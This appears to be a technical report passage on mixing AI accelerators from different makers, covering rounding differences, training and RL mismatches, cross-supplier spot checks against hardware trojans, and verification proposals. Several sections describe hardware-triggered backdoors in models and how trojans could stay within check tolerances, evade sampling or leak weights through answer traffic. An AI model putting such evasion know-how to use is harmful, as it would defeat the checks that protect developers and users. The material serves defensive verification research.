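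Real accelerators add in wider formats, so their errors are much smaller. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues filled a 100-by-100 matrix with 0.01, multiplied it by itself and added up the diagonal. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two chips ran different multiplication programs that grouped the additions differently.

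### Where the makers' chips differ

Some of the differences come from how the circuits are designed. An accelerator's matrix unit multiplies pairs of numbers, adds a small group of products at once, and adds the result to a running total. The makers don't document how these units round. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked out how AMD's units round by choosing inputs for which each possible design would give a different answer. Their software model of AMD's MI300 chips then matched the hardware on at least 10 million random inputs in each format they checked.

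| Feature of the matrix unit | Nvidia H100 and B200 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Products added at once, 16-bit inputs | 16 | 8 |
| Binary places kept while adding them | 25 | 24 |
| When the running total joins the sum | Together with the products | After the products |
| Final rounding to FP32 | Toward zero | To the nearest value |
| Products added at once, 8-bit inputs | 32 | 16, in two groups of 8 |
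| Binary places kept, 8-bit inputs | 13 (H100), 25 (B200) | 24 |

Khattak and his co-authors conclude that no software setting can make these units give exactly the same results. Results also differ between generations of one maker's chips, so *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) had to describe eleven Nvidia GPUs separately.

Software adds more differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model whose training outsiders can rerun and check, explains several of them. For example, a chip can calculate a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, or in two that each round, and compilers for different chips differ in which they use. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.03 is 1.47, which rounds to 1.5. If the chip first rounds 1.44 to 1.4, it gets 1.43, which rounds to 1.4.

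Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, numbers too close to zero for the format to store with full precision. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. AMD's MI250 also replaces them with zero when it multiplies 16-bit matrices, but the newer MI300X keeps them.

Functions such as the exponential, which language models use in every attention layer, cannot generally be computed exactly in floating point. Each chipmaker's library approximates them differently, so the last digits can differ. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that two programs can use the same number formats throughout and still round at different points in a calculation.

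Random numbers can cause much larger differences. Training uses them to set the initial weights and, in some recipes, to decide whether to round a number up or down. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three unrelated sequences from the same seed. They fix this with a generator that calculates each random number from only the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same one.

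### Eight-bit and four-bit formats

Short number formats save memory and time, but chipmakers do not all use the same ones. AMD's MI300 series encodes 8-bit numbers differently from the industry standard. In the more precise of the two 8-bit formats, the largest number is 240 on the MI300 and 448 in the standard, and most bit patterns have half their standard value on the MI300. If an operator copied standard 8-bit weights to an MI300 without converting them, nearly all would be half their correct value, an error large enough to notice easily.

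Four-bit formats can represent so few values that each block of neighboring values needs a shared scale, a number that multiplies every stored value in the block. In MXFP4, an open standard that both AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's Blackwell support, a block has 32 values and the scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's own NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and allows scales between powers of two. Suppose the largest number in a block is 9 and another is 4. MXFP4 would normally use a scale of 2. Dividing by 2 gives 4.5 and 2, which are rounded to 4 and 2 and represent 8 and 4 when multiplied by the scale. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.5, which gives 6 and 2.67. These are rounded to 6 and 3 and represent 9 and 4.5. A layer trained in one format would therefore have slightly different weights after conversion to the other.

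### Random noise and systematic bias

Rounding errors matter much less if their directions are random. If 10,000 additions each introduce an error of one unit, equally likely to be up or down, the errors mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 100 units, compared with 10,000 if every error is in the same direction.

AMD's chips do their final rounding to the nearest value, so they round up about as often as down. Nvidia's matrix units round toward zero, which makes totals slightly too small in magnitude. When Khattak and his colleagues simulated long 16-bit matrix multiplications, the error on Nvidia's B200 was consistently larger than on the AMD chips and grew with the length of the sums. A bias of this size evidently doesn't ruin training, since developers have trained many leading models on Nvidia chips. But it shows that two makers' errors may not average out, no matter how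 many steps a run has.

### How differences spread through a run

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on AMD's MI350X and on Nvidia's GB200, using 4-bit arithmetic and each maker's ordinary matrix software. Both runs began with identical weights and received the same data in the same order. Their losses differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75 percent on educational web text and 1.19 percent on computer code, with peaks of 13 and 20 percent.

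Those peaks come from training steps that each used only one sequence of 4,096 tokens (word pieces). A frontier run averages over millions of tokens per step, which would smooth out much of the variation. Some divergence also occurs when every chip comes from one maker. Changing the number of AMD GPUs during an ordinary 4-bit run moved the loss by up to 4.2 percent from that of an uninterrupted run. Shorter number formats make this worse. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with 4-bit arithmetic as with 16-bit BF16.

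Two runs that diverge in this way end with different weights, but the models can be equally good, as with two runs that use different random seeds. Divergence is more dangerous when it occurs within one run, between copies of the model that should be identical.

In data parallelism, copies of the model can become different if each supplier's chips update their own copy of the weights. The all-reduce gives every chip the same average gradient, but the chips may round differently when they apply it. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a BF16 weight is exactly 1, and one chip calculates an increase of 0.0040 while another calculates 0.0038. The first rounds the new weight to 1.0078 and the second leaves it at 1. From then on, the cluster averages gradients from two slightly different models, and the usual procedure doesn't make their weights match again.

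An operator can prevent this by having one chip calculate each updated weight and send it to all the others. Storing a more precise copy of the weights also makes the jumps much smaller. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem in H2 because they divided the model by layers, which kept all copies of a given layer on one type of chip.

Dividing the model by layers also means each chip runs both the forward and backward passes for its own layers. If different chips ran the two passes, the gradient would be for a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the output. In an extreme case, it could point the wrong way. Suppose a model's exact output is 2.5 and the right answer is 2.6. A chip that rounds the output to 2 would calculate that it should rise, while one that rounds it to 3 would calculate that it should fall.

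### H2's comparison with an Nvidia A100

Before combining their four unnamed types of chip, Tang and colleagues tested whether each could train a model properly by itself. They trained a model of 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each type and on Nvidia's A100, with the same data. They then calculated the mean relative error

MRE = (1/n) · Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

where *yᵢ* is the A100's loss at step *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the other chip's loss at that step, and *n* is 300. If the A100's loss were 2.000 and the other chip's 2.024, that step would contribute 1.2 percent. The pass mark was 1.5 percent.

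| Chip type | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| A | 0.391% |
| B | 0.477% |
| C | 0.584% |
| D | 1.215% |

All four passed, which is good evidence against gross errors such as a misread format or a broken operation. It is weaker evidence against small, persistent errors, because the formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative. A chip whose loss was always 0.5 percent too high would score the same as one whose loss alternated between 0.5 percent too high and 0.5 percent too low. A second A100 run with a different order of addition would have shown how much of the error was ordinary noise.

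The pass mark is also loose for a long run. In Open-1B's training, the loss on text kept out of training fell from 2.61 after 250 billion tokens to 2.58 after 400 billion, or about 1.2 percent. A lasting gap as large as chip D's average error would therefore have cancelled out the improvement from the last 150 billion tokens of that run.

Some numerical faults appear long after step 300. Donaghy and colleagues found one that began after about 2,000 steps while they were developing Open-1B, whose final run took 80,957 steps. Their software rounded the weights to 8-bit integers for most matrix multiplications, and training adjusted the spacing between the permitted values. The spacing slowly grew until it exceeded the range of the weights, and the gradients in the first block of the model exploded. Another fault appeared only after about 25,000 steps. An 8-bit backward calculation was returning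 zero for part of the gradient, and another part of the model grew steadily to compensate.

Both faults came from one team's own numerical choices on hardware it knew well, not from mixing makers, but each new type of chip brings more such choices. The loss of the final run, which used 8-bit multiplications, also slowly diverged from that of a BF16 run on the same data, until the two differed by about 0.2, or roughly 8 percent. A short test can miss such a gap while it is still small.

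### Generating on one chip and training on another

Small numerical differences can do more harm in reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another calculates the gradients. Both should assign the same probability to each token, but their results often differ because they round differently.

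Mixing suppliers is also convenient during generation, because the generating chips only have to send finished answers. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) tests spreading generation over three types of accelerator in separate clusters while keeping all training on Nvidia's H800.

The gap between the two programs can ruin a run. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four runs on a 14-billion-weight model that learned steadily and then collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help, and the researchers traced the problem to the mismatch between generation and training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the cause with a generation program that matches the training program bit for bit. It compared two runs that differed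 only in the generation program. With vLLM, a widely used generation program, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching program, it rose to 0.534.

The same study traced some of the failures to a bias in one common method, where the mismatch distorted updates for tokens in bad answers more than for tokens in good ones. In another test, covering the first ten steps of a run, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens in the wrong direction, compared with none when the programs matched.

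Differences also add up over a long answer. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average mismatch of 0.0008 per token, on a logarithmic scale, with standard vLLM. At that rate, the mismatch over a 10,000-token answer would total 8. The generating program would then typically give its answer about 3,000 (e⁸) times the probability that the training program would.

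These mismatches came mainly from software. Different chips could widen them, but there is little evidence on how much. *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a secondhand summary, reports a mismatch of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 and 0.01 to 1 on its A100, with the same code. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the size of the mismatch also depends on how the weights have changed during training, and that smaller updates can suppress it. A test at the start of a run may therefore underestimate the mismatch later on.

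Developers can correct for part of the mismatch. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.12, they can multiply that token's influence on training by 1.2, usually with a cap on the multiplier. They can also discard answers on which the programs disagree too much, a method from Liu and colleagues that DeepSeek adopted for its V3.2 model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that such corrections fix the gradient but still tune the model for the training program's arithmetic, even though users get answers computed with the generating program's. It proposes running both programs in FP16 instead of BF16. FP16 keeps 11 binary digits where BF16 keeps eight, so its rounding errors are about one eighth as large, but it can't represent numbers above 65,504. Using FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate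 it.

### What it costs to make the numbers agree

The simplest remedy for a mixed cluster is to use a number format that every chip supports. An operator combining the MI350X with Blackwell could use MXFP4 instead of NVFP4, but would lose any accuracy that NVFP4's finer scales would have added.

Keeping running totals in a more precise format shrinks the remaining differences. Open-1B stored its weights in BF16 but added up gradients in FP32. Each extra binary digit of precision halves the rounding error, but using FP32 instead of BF16 doubles the data the chips exchange. 64-bit totals would be even more precise, but AI accelerators handle 64-bit arithmetic far more slowly.

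Neither measure catches a badly written operation, so Tang and colleagues also aligned the chips one operation at a time before comparing whole models. Their tools recorded real inputs and outputs during training, compared each operation's results across chips, and looked for numbers that had grown too large for their format. The method slows the finished system only slightly, but engineers have to repeat much of the work whenever a maker releases a new chip or changes its software.

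The most thorough remedy is a library that forces every chip to give identical results. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, which fixes the order of every addition and replaces the chipmakers' versions of functions such as the exponential with its own. Every chip is then limited to what the least capable one can do. For example, Apple's GPUs turn subnormals (numbers very close to zero) into zero, so RepOps makes all other chips do the same.

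Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens with RepOps, using only Nvidia H100s. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software, depending on the number of servers. Outsiders can repeat individual training steps on other Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors, but AMD's accelerators are not listed as supported.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method for 4-bit training with much less overhead. Products of 4-bit numbers have very few digits, so FP32 can often hold their sum exactly. When no rounding is needed, the order of addition and the chipmaker's rounding rule don't affect the result. This avoids the obstacle Khattak and colleagues described without changing how the matrix units work. In a 200-step run, 99.2 percent of the matrix results needed no more than FP32's 24 binary digits.

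CertiSum has to confirm this without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a chip multiplies the rows (3, −2, 4) and (5, 1, 2) entry by entry and adds the products. Ignoring signs, the first row adds up to 9, and the largest number in the second is 5. No partial sum can exceed 9 × 5 = 45, which is far below the limit of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). The software can prepare the 9 and the 5 in advance and reuse them for many results. When this test and two stricter ones all fail, CertiSum recalculates the result exactly by a slower method.

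With CertiSum, the AMD and Nvidia runs had bit-for-bit identical losses at all 200 steps and identical final weights. On AMD chips, at the larger batch sizes tested, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than in similar 4-bit training without the guarantee. It was still usually faster than BF16. Each run used only one maker's chips, so nobody has yet shown the method working in a run that mixes them.

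*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a narrower option for reinforcement learning, in which the generation and training programs use a shared method to execute the model. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 25 percent, and it doesn't guarantee that chips from different makers will produce the same numbers.

Most mixed runs could probably work with common formats and careful alignment, because training tolerates random noise. Exact agreement matters more when an operator wants to trace a bug or compare suppliers' results for signs of tampering.

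### Models that behave differently on different hardware

Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can also exploit these differences. By altering a model before its release, the attacker can make it classify a chosen image correctly on one type of GPU and wrongly on another. The attack succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts on nearly every pair of GPUs, and the altered models kept almost all of their accuracy on other images.

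Mixing suppliers increases this risk. If a developer tests a model on one supplier's chips and serves it on another's, the tests could miss behavior that appears only on the second. Using a single maker doesn't remove the risk, since the experiments showed it using only Nvidia GPUs. Möller and colleagues expect differences between makers to give attackers more to exploit, but they tested only image classifiers. A foundry that can alter chips but not the model couldn't carry out this attack.

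Running the same tests on every type of chip that will serve the model would help only if the tests happened to include the attacker's chosen inputs. A little extra training on clean data worked better. A single training step removed about 94 percent of the backdoors in one type of model and more than 99 percent in the other two.

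## Checking one supplier's chips against another's

An operator can train on one supplier's accelerators, repeat a small random sample of the work on a second supplier's, and compare the results. This is probably the strongest security use of a second supplier. It can expose a trojan that corrupts training, which dividing the work between suppliers can't do, and it takes far less compute than running everything twice. The two kinds of chip also never have to exchange data in the middle of a training step.

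### How a spot check works

In the earlier example, 8,192 accelerators ran 64 copies of a model. The gradient that one copy computes in one step is a convenient unit to check. A run of 100,000 steps produces 6.4 million of these gradients.

The operator first records the inputs to each piece of work (the weights, training examples and random seeds) and the resulting gradient, before the all-reduce combines it with the others. Storing all of this for the whole run would take far too much space, so the operator could keep full records for a few minutes and after that only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.

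A trojan could defeat the check by giving the recording software correct numbers and sending different ones to the other chips. The record should therefore show what actually left the chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes network taps, simple devices that hash the traffic on a cable. A tap could probably only sample the traffic on links that carry gradients, because those links are so fast.

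The operator also has to confirm that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Otherwise a trojan could alter the weights between steps, and a recomputation from the altered weights would still match the step's output. The all-reduce needs its own check.

The operator draws the random sample only after the chips have finished, so a trojan can't give correct results on only the pieces that will be checked. The second supplier's chips then receive the inputs but not the recorded gradient. Cankaya recommends withholding the gradient because a compromised checking chip could otherwise return it without doing the calculation.

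Finally, the operator needs a measure of disagreement. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying training, reruns short segments of a run and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where *w* is the set of weights at the start of the segment, *w′* the recorded weights at the end, *ŵ* the recomputed weights at the end, and the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If the segment moved the weights by 10 units and the two end points are 0.02 apart, the error is 0.2 percent. The verifier sets the tolerance by rerunning segments known to be correct and multiplying the largest error by a safety margin. If that error was 0.1 percent and the margin is 3, the tolerance is 0.3 percent and the segment passes.

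### Which supplier is wrong?

A mismatch alone does not show which supplier is at fault. A trojan in the first supplier's chips may have corrupted the run, or one in the checking chips may have corrupted the check. An attacker could also use the checking chips to disrupt a healthy run by raising repeated false alarms.

Most mismatches will probably have innocent causes, such as a software bug or a defective chip. Cankaya warns that an attacker can disguise an attack as such a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as an attack would soon make the system unworkable. Cankaya therefore proposes that both sides learn the typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate.

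A first test is to repeat the calculation on other chips of the same model. If only one chip gives the odd result, it is probably defective, but if they all do, the cause is more likely the software, the design or the foundry. A trojan triggered by a date or a count of operations might not activate again, so a normal result on the repeat doesn't rule out tampering by the supplier.

When two suppliers' chips give different results, the operator could run the job on a third supplier's chips and accept the majority result, but would need software for a third kind of accelerator. *Verde* describes a less demanding method called refereed delegation, in which two parties run the same job and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute. The referee compares hashes of the states that each party saved and finds the first stretch of training on which they differ. The parties rerun that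 stretch, saving more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to one step. They then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in that step. The referee repeats only the first operation whose outputs differ, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

With 20 saved states at each level, the parties rerun less than 6 percent of the training, and the saved weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up a few hundred gigabytes. A spot check avoids this stage because the operator already knows which step is in dispute. The operator could use a slow processor whose supply chain it trusts as the referee between two fast accelerators it doesn't trust. The correct result wins if at least one of the two accelerators is sound, but no dispute arises if both return the same wrong number.

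### How many pieces to check

If a share *q* of the pieces is corrupt and the operator checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one corrupt piece is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of pieces corrupted | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 64,000 checks (1% of the example run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 99.8% |
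| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 6% |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the run. If a trojan corrupts one piece in a thousand, 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching it, whether the run has a million pieces or a billion. Spot checks can therefore catch a trojan that interferes regularly while adding little compute to a large run.

Spot checks are a poor defense against rare, targeted corruption. If one piece in a million is corrupt, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding a corrupt piece, and the operator would need about 3 million checks to reach 95 percent. In the example run, that rate means about six corrupt pieces in total. An attacker who needed only six would probably go undetected even if the operator checked 1 percent of all pieces.

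Six corrupt gradients are unlikely to do much to a training run. Each is averaged with 63 others, and the result moves the weights only slightly. A gradient large enough to matter by itself would probably show up in the loss. A trojan would probably have to interfere many times to plant a behavior during training. If it corrupted 229 pieces, a 1 percent sample would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one.

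A finished model is more exposed, because an attacker may want only a single wrong answer. The hardware backdoors that researchers have demonstrated respond to a particular pattern or word in the input. A random sample of users' requests would almost never contain that trigger, so altered chips would pass a check based on such a sample.

Checking suspicious segments as well as random ones could help. *Verde* describes earlier methods that repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, but notes that researchers have found many practical attacks on them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional replays, and reports little overhead on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. This method is meant to expose trainers who misreport how they trained a model, and a trojan that changes a few numbers in an otherwise correct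 run leaves much less evidence.

### Corruption that fits within the tolerance

The table assumes that checking a corrupt piece always reveals the corruption. But two suppliers' chips round differently, so the operator has to accept small differences, and a trojan can make changes small enough to pass. If half of the corrupt pieces stay within the tolerance, the effective value of *q* halves. With one piece in a thousand corrupted, the chance of detection with 3,000 checks then falls from 95 to 78 percent. If all the corrupt pieces stay within the tolerance, the chance is zero no matter how many pieces the operator checks.

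The most detailed measurements come from Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*. They ran several models on four types of Nvidia GPU and compared the output of every operation. The average differences were typically between one part in a million and one part in 100,000. They set the tolerance for each operation at three times the largest differences they had seen. With these tolerances, 1,000 correct runs of each model they tested raised no false alarms.

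Yao and colleagues then attacked their own scheme. A program searched for tiny changes to many operations that would together switch the model's answer while each stayed within its tolerance. No attempt succeeded, even when they tripled the tolerances. They also tried tolerances calculated from rounding theory, which for language models were 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured ones. When they treated rounding errors as random, up to 2.4 percent of attempts succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. When they assumed the worst case, in which all the errors add up, up to 58.6 percent succeeded on an older model, BERT-large. An operator should therefore measure the tolerances on real chips.

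These results may be too optimistic for checking one maker's chips against another's during training. All four GPUs were Nvidia's, and Yao and colleagues say that other accelerators would need their own calibration. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic. BF16's rounding steps are 65,536 times as coarse, so its tolerances would have to be much wider. However, every check starts from the recorded weights, which helps the operator because differences don't build up from step to step as they do between two separate runs.

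*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that feeds a model's answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens with the same random numbers. More than 98 percent of tokens match exactly. Even covering two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H200, required a noticeably wider tolerance. With that tolerance, the method still caught large changes to one of the models, but had trouble with the smallest change tested, a slight increase in the randomness of its answers. It performed much better on matching hardware.

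A trojan in a training run could also push the weights in the same direction for thousands of steps, whereas the attacks on TAO had to switch a single answer. The trojan's changes would add up over those steps, while random rounding errors would mostly cancel out.

The operator can use the same arithmetic to find the trojan, by averaging the differences instead of judging each check separately. Suppose rounding typically makes the two suppliers' results differ by 0.0003 in either direction, and a trojan adds 0.0001 every time. The operator couldn't detect this from a single check. But over 3,000 checks, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.0003 / √3,000, or 0.0000055, so the trojan's 0.0001 stands out.

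However, unaltered chips can also differ consistently, because Nvidia's matrix units have a rounding bias that AMD's lack. The operator would first have to measure this normal bias as a baseline, on chips that might already contain the trojan. If the trojan was already active, the baseline would include its effects.

### Comparing every bit

If both suppliers' chips gave identical numbers, the operator could set the tolerance to zero and any difference would be suspicious. There is some disagreement over whether this is practical. *OVIG* (2026), which compares gradients within a measured tolerance, describes exact replay as hard to use in training software optimized for speed.

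More encouragingly, *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. The software that made this possible lengthened each step by about 9 to 13 percent.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) imitates an accelerator's rounding on an ordinary processor, without changing the accelerator's software. The emulator predicted every bit of the intermediate results when a 4-billion-weight model ran on four types of Nvidia GPU. The accelerator's operator only has to record details such as the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. Because Intel makes many of its own server processors, a developer could use this method to check its accelerators against chips from a second foundry without needing a second type of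 accelerator. But the emulator doesn't yet cover AMD's accelerators or the backward calculations in training. Some backward calculations also add numbers in an unpredictable order unless the developer chooses slower alternatives.

| Method | What it repeats | Comparison | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verde* | Training and answering | Exact | 67% more time to train a 1-billion-weight model on an A100 |
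| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning | Exact | 9 to 13% more time per step |
| Cankaya's emulator | Answering | Exact | No slowdown for the accelerator; slow to check |
| Yao and colleagues | Answering | Within a tolerance | 0.3% more time; a dispute takes 0.39 to 1.24 runs of the model |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Answering | Statistical | No slowdown for the accelerator |

No one has yet used these methods to check one maker's accelerators against another's during a large training run. The closest result is CertiSum's pair of identical runs on AMD and Nvidia chips. An operator who accepted CertiSum's slowdown could require the two makers' 4-bit training results to match exactly.

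Exact agreement may also slow training more as a cluster grows. In Donaghy and colleagues' Open-1B project, an all-reduce with a fixed order of addition took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's ordinary version on two servers and 1.59 times as long on four. Hashing the run for later audits reduced training speed by 5 percent on one server and 17 percent on four.

### Proposals for checking rival states

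Much of the thinking about recomputation on different hardware comes from research on international agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of AI, each would want proof that the other's data centers ran only what it had declared. The suspect here is the data center's owner rather than a foundry, but inspectors also have to worry about trojans in the chips they use for checking.

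*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers rerunning part of the work in a data center that both sides trust. Both would need confidence that nobody in the supply chain had tampered with the data center's chips. The report names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that could do so, and concludes that gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration.

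Cankaya's working paper aims to avoid the need for chips that everyone trusts. It calls for at least three small computing systems with different supply chains, hardware and software. Each side trusts one, and a third party trusts another. All the systems receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match. For a developer worried about foundries, this means the checking chips can contain trojans, as long as those trojans wouldn't produce the same wrong answer on every system.

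Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar suggestion in a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They write that running a computation on devices from different suppliers could detect "uncoordinated backdoor activation." Coordinated backdoors are harder to rule out. Both suppliers' chips process the same training examples, so a trigger hidden in the data could set off a trojan in each. If both trojans then set the same gradients to zero, the results would match.

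Comparing Nvidia and AMD chips has some value even when TSMC makes both, because to escape detection an attacker at TSMC would have to make trojans in two different designs return the same wrong numbers.

Baker and colleagues also discuss how to inspect random samples of chips under electron microscopes on a large scale. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so scanning them one at a time would be slow. Inspectors could instead grind many copies of the chip down to different layers and scan the copies in parallel. They would then have to confirm that the layout matches the design and that the design itself is clean. The RAND paper describes this work as technically ambitious and likely to be expensive.

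The two working papers differ on how much such scans would find. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a limited scan may reveal even trojans that rely on analog effects. Cankaya cites a trojan made only by changing the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Comparing results avoids this dispute because it checks for a trojan's effects instead of its circuit. But it can find a trojan only after it has acted, while a scan might find one before the chips are used.

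### Hardware for a 1 percent sample

The number of checking chips an operator needs is roughly

M = s · N · c / r

where *s* is the share of the work to repeat, *N* is the number of chips in the main cluster, *c* is the extra time that the checking software adds (1 for none), and *r* is the speed of a checking chip compared with a main one.

The largest job OpenAI has described used 75,000 accelerators. Checking a 1 percent sample of that work on another supplier's chips would take 750 chips if they were equally fast. In the test that combined AMD's MI325X with Nvidia's H200, the AMD server ran at 92 to 97 percent of the Nvidia server's speed, so at that speed the operator would need about 770 to 820. If the checking chips were half as fast and exact arithmetic added 67 percent to their time, the operator would need about 2,500, or 3.3 percent of the main cluster's count.

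A smaller sample may be enough. In the example with 8,192 accelerators, one copy of the model occupies 128 chips. A checking group of 128 equally fast chips could do 3,000 checks in the time that 3,000 training steps take, so it would be busy for 3 percent of a 100,000-step run.

The checking chips don't have to copy the main cluster's layout either. Donaghy and colleagues' audit software repeats a whole cluster's training step on a single device by computing each GPU's share in turn and adding the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. This is slow, but the delay is acceptable as long as the checking chips keep up on average.

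The software would probably take more effort than the hardware. The operator needs a second version of the training program that gives closely matching numbers, and has to update it whenever the main program changes. Unlike in a mixed cluster, a crash or a slow chip on the checking side doesn't hold up the run.

### Undoing the damage

Comparison detects corruption only after the training run has used the wrong numbers. With a 1 percent sample, a check would catch one corrupt piece in about 100, on average. If a trojan corrupted one piece in a thousand, catching it would take an average of about 1,560 steps of the example run. To be 95 percent sure of still having a clean checkpoint when the corruption was found, the operator would need to keep checkpoints going back about 4,700 steps. Byzantine-robust aggregation, a family of methods for combining gradients when some may be bad, could limit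 the damage in the meantime.

The operator would also need enough clean chips to continue the training, because a checking group 1 percent the size of the main cluster can't take it over.

Comparing results does not prevent a chip from leaking the model's weights or shutting down. A chip that secretly sends out weights can still return correct gradients and so pass every check. A chip that has shut down returns no results, so the operator would notice without any checks. The checking chips also hold the model's weights, so they need the same strict limits on outgoing traffic as the main cluster.

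## Keeping each cluster on one supplier and mixing between clusters

A developer can use several suppliers without connecting their chips to each other by filling each cluster with one supplier's accelerators and running each job in a single cluster. The developer then has a diverse fleet rather than a mixed cluster. At least one frontier developer already has a diverse fleet, which needs no shared communication library and no careful division of layers.

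### What the largest developers use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest example. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's stock market prospectus from October also lists AMD's GPUs. The company uses more than one million Trainium2 chips.

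Anthropic's April announcement leaves open whether any single training run has used chips from two makers at once. The known clusters look separate. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes Project Rainier, an Indiana cluster with roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and a parallel expansion on TPUs in Google's cloud.

Other developers have depended more on one maker. Google has long relied on its own TPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, and *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number for Llama 4 at 32,000. xAI built Colossus around Nvidia accelerators, and its parent company, SpaceX, now rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. OpenAI is a major Nvidia customer, but it and Meta have also committed to AMD's Helios racks.

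Companies give commercial and practical reasons for using several suppliers. Anthropic wants to run each workload on the chip that suits it best, which it expects to give customers better performance and greater resilience. Its prospectus also lists lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. According to Fortune (2025), Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building their own chips to hedge against Nvidia's dominance. Financing can instead encourage a company to stay with one supplier. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes Nvidia as backing OpenAI's debts while OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips.

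None of these reasons involves hardware trojans. Anthropic's fleet would also offer little protection against a compromised foundry, because TSMC makes the logic dies for all four companies that design the fleet's accelerators.

### How a fleet limits each payload

A diverse fleet works best against a trojan that stops chips. Suppose a developer trains on 60,000 of supplier A's accelerators and answers users' requests on 40,000 of supplier B's. If all of A's chips stop, B's cluster keeps serving users. The training run also depends on only one supplier, so at the illustrative risk of 2 percent per supplier, its chance of being halted is 2 percent, compared with about 4 percent in a cluster that needs both suppliers.

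The developer would still have to move the halted run to another cluster. If the run had 20 days left and the two kinds of chip were equally fast, finishing it on B's smaller cluster would take 30 days, and users would have no service during that time. As in a mixed cluster, moving to the other kind of chip would be quick only if the developer had prepared for it.

A developer with a fleet of single-supplier clusters can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping an unreleased model in one cluster, so that only one supplier's accelerators hold the weights. Most mixed clusters don't allow this. The protection ends when the developer copies the model to other clusters to serve users, because a trojan in any of them could then leak it.

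Serving clusters are also harder to seal than training clusters, because they have to send answers out. A cluster that sends 10,000 answers a second, at 4 kilobytes each, has 40 megabytes of legitimate outgoing traffic every second. If a trojan could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic, it could send out a two-terabyte model in about 58 days. The thief would also need a way to collect those answers, but the developer can't simply cap outgoing traffic at a very low rate.

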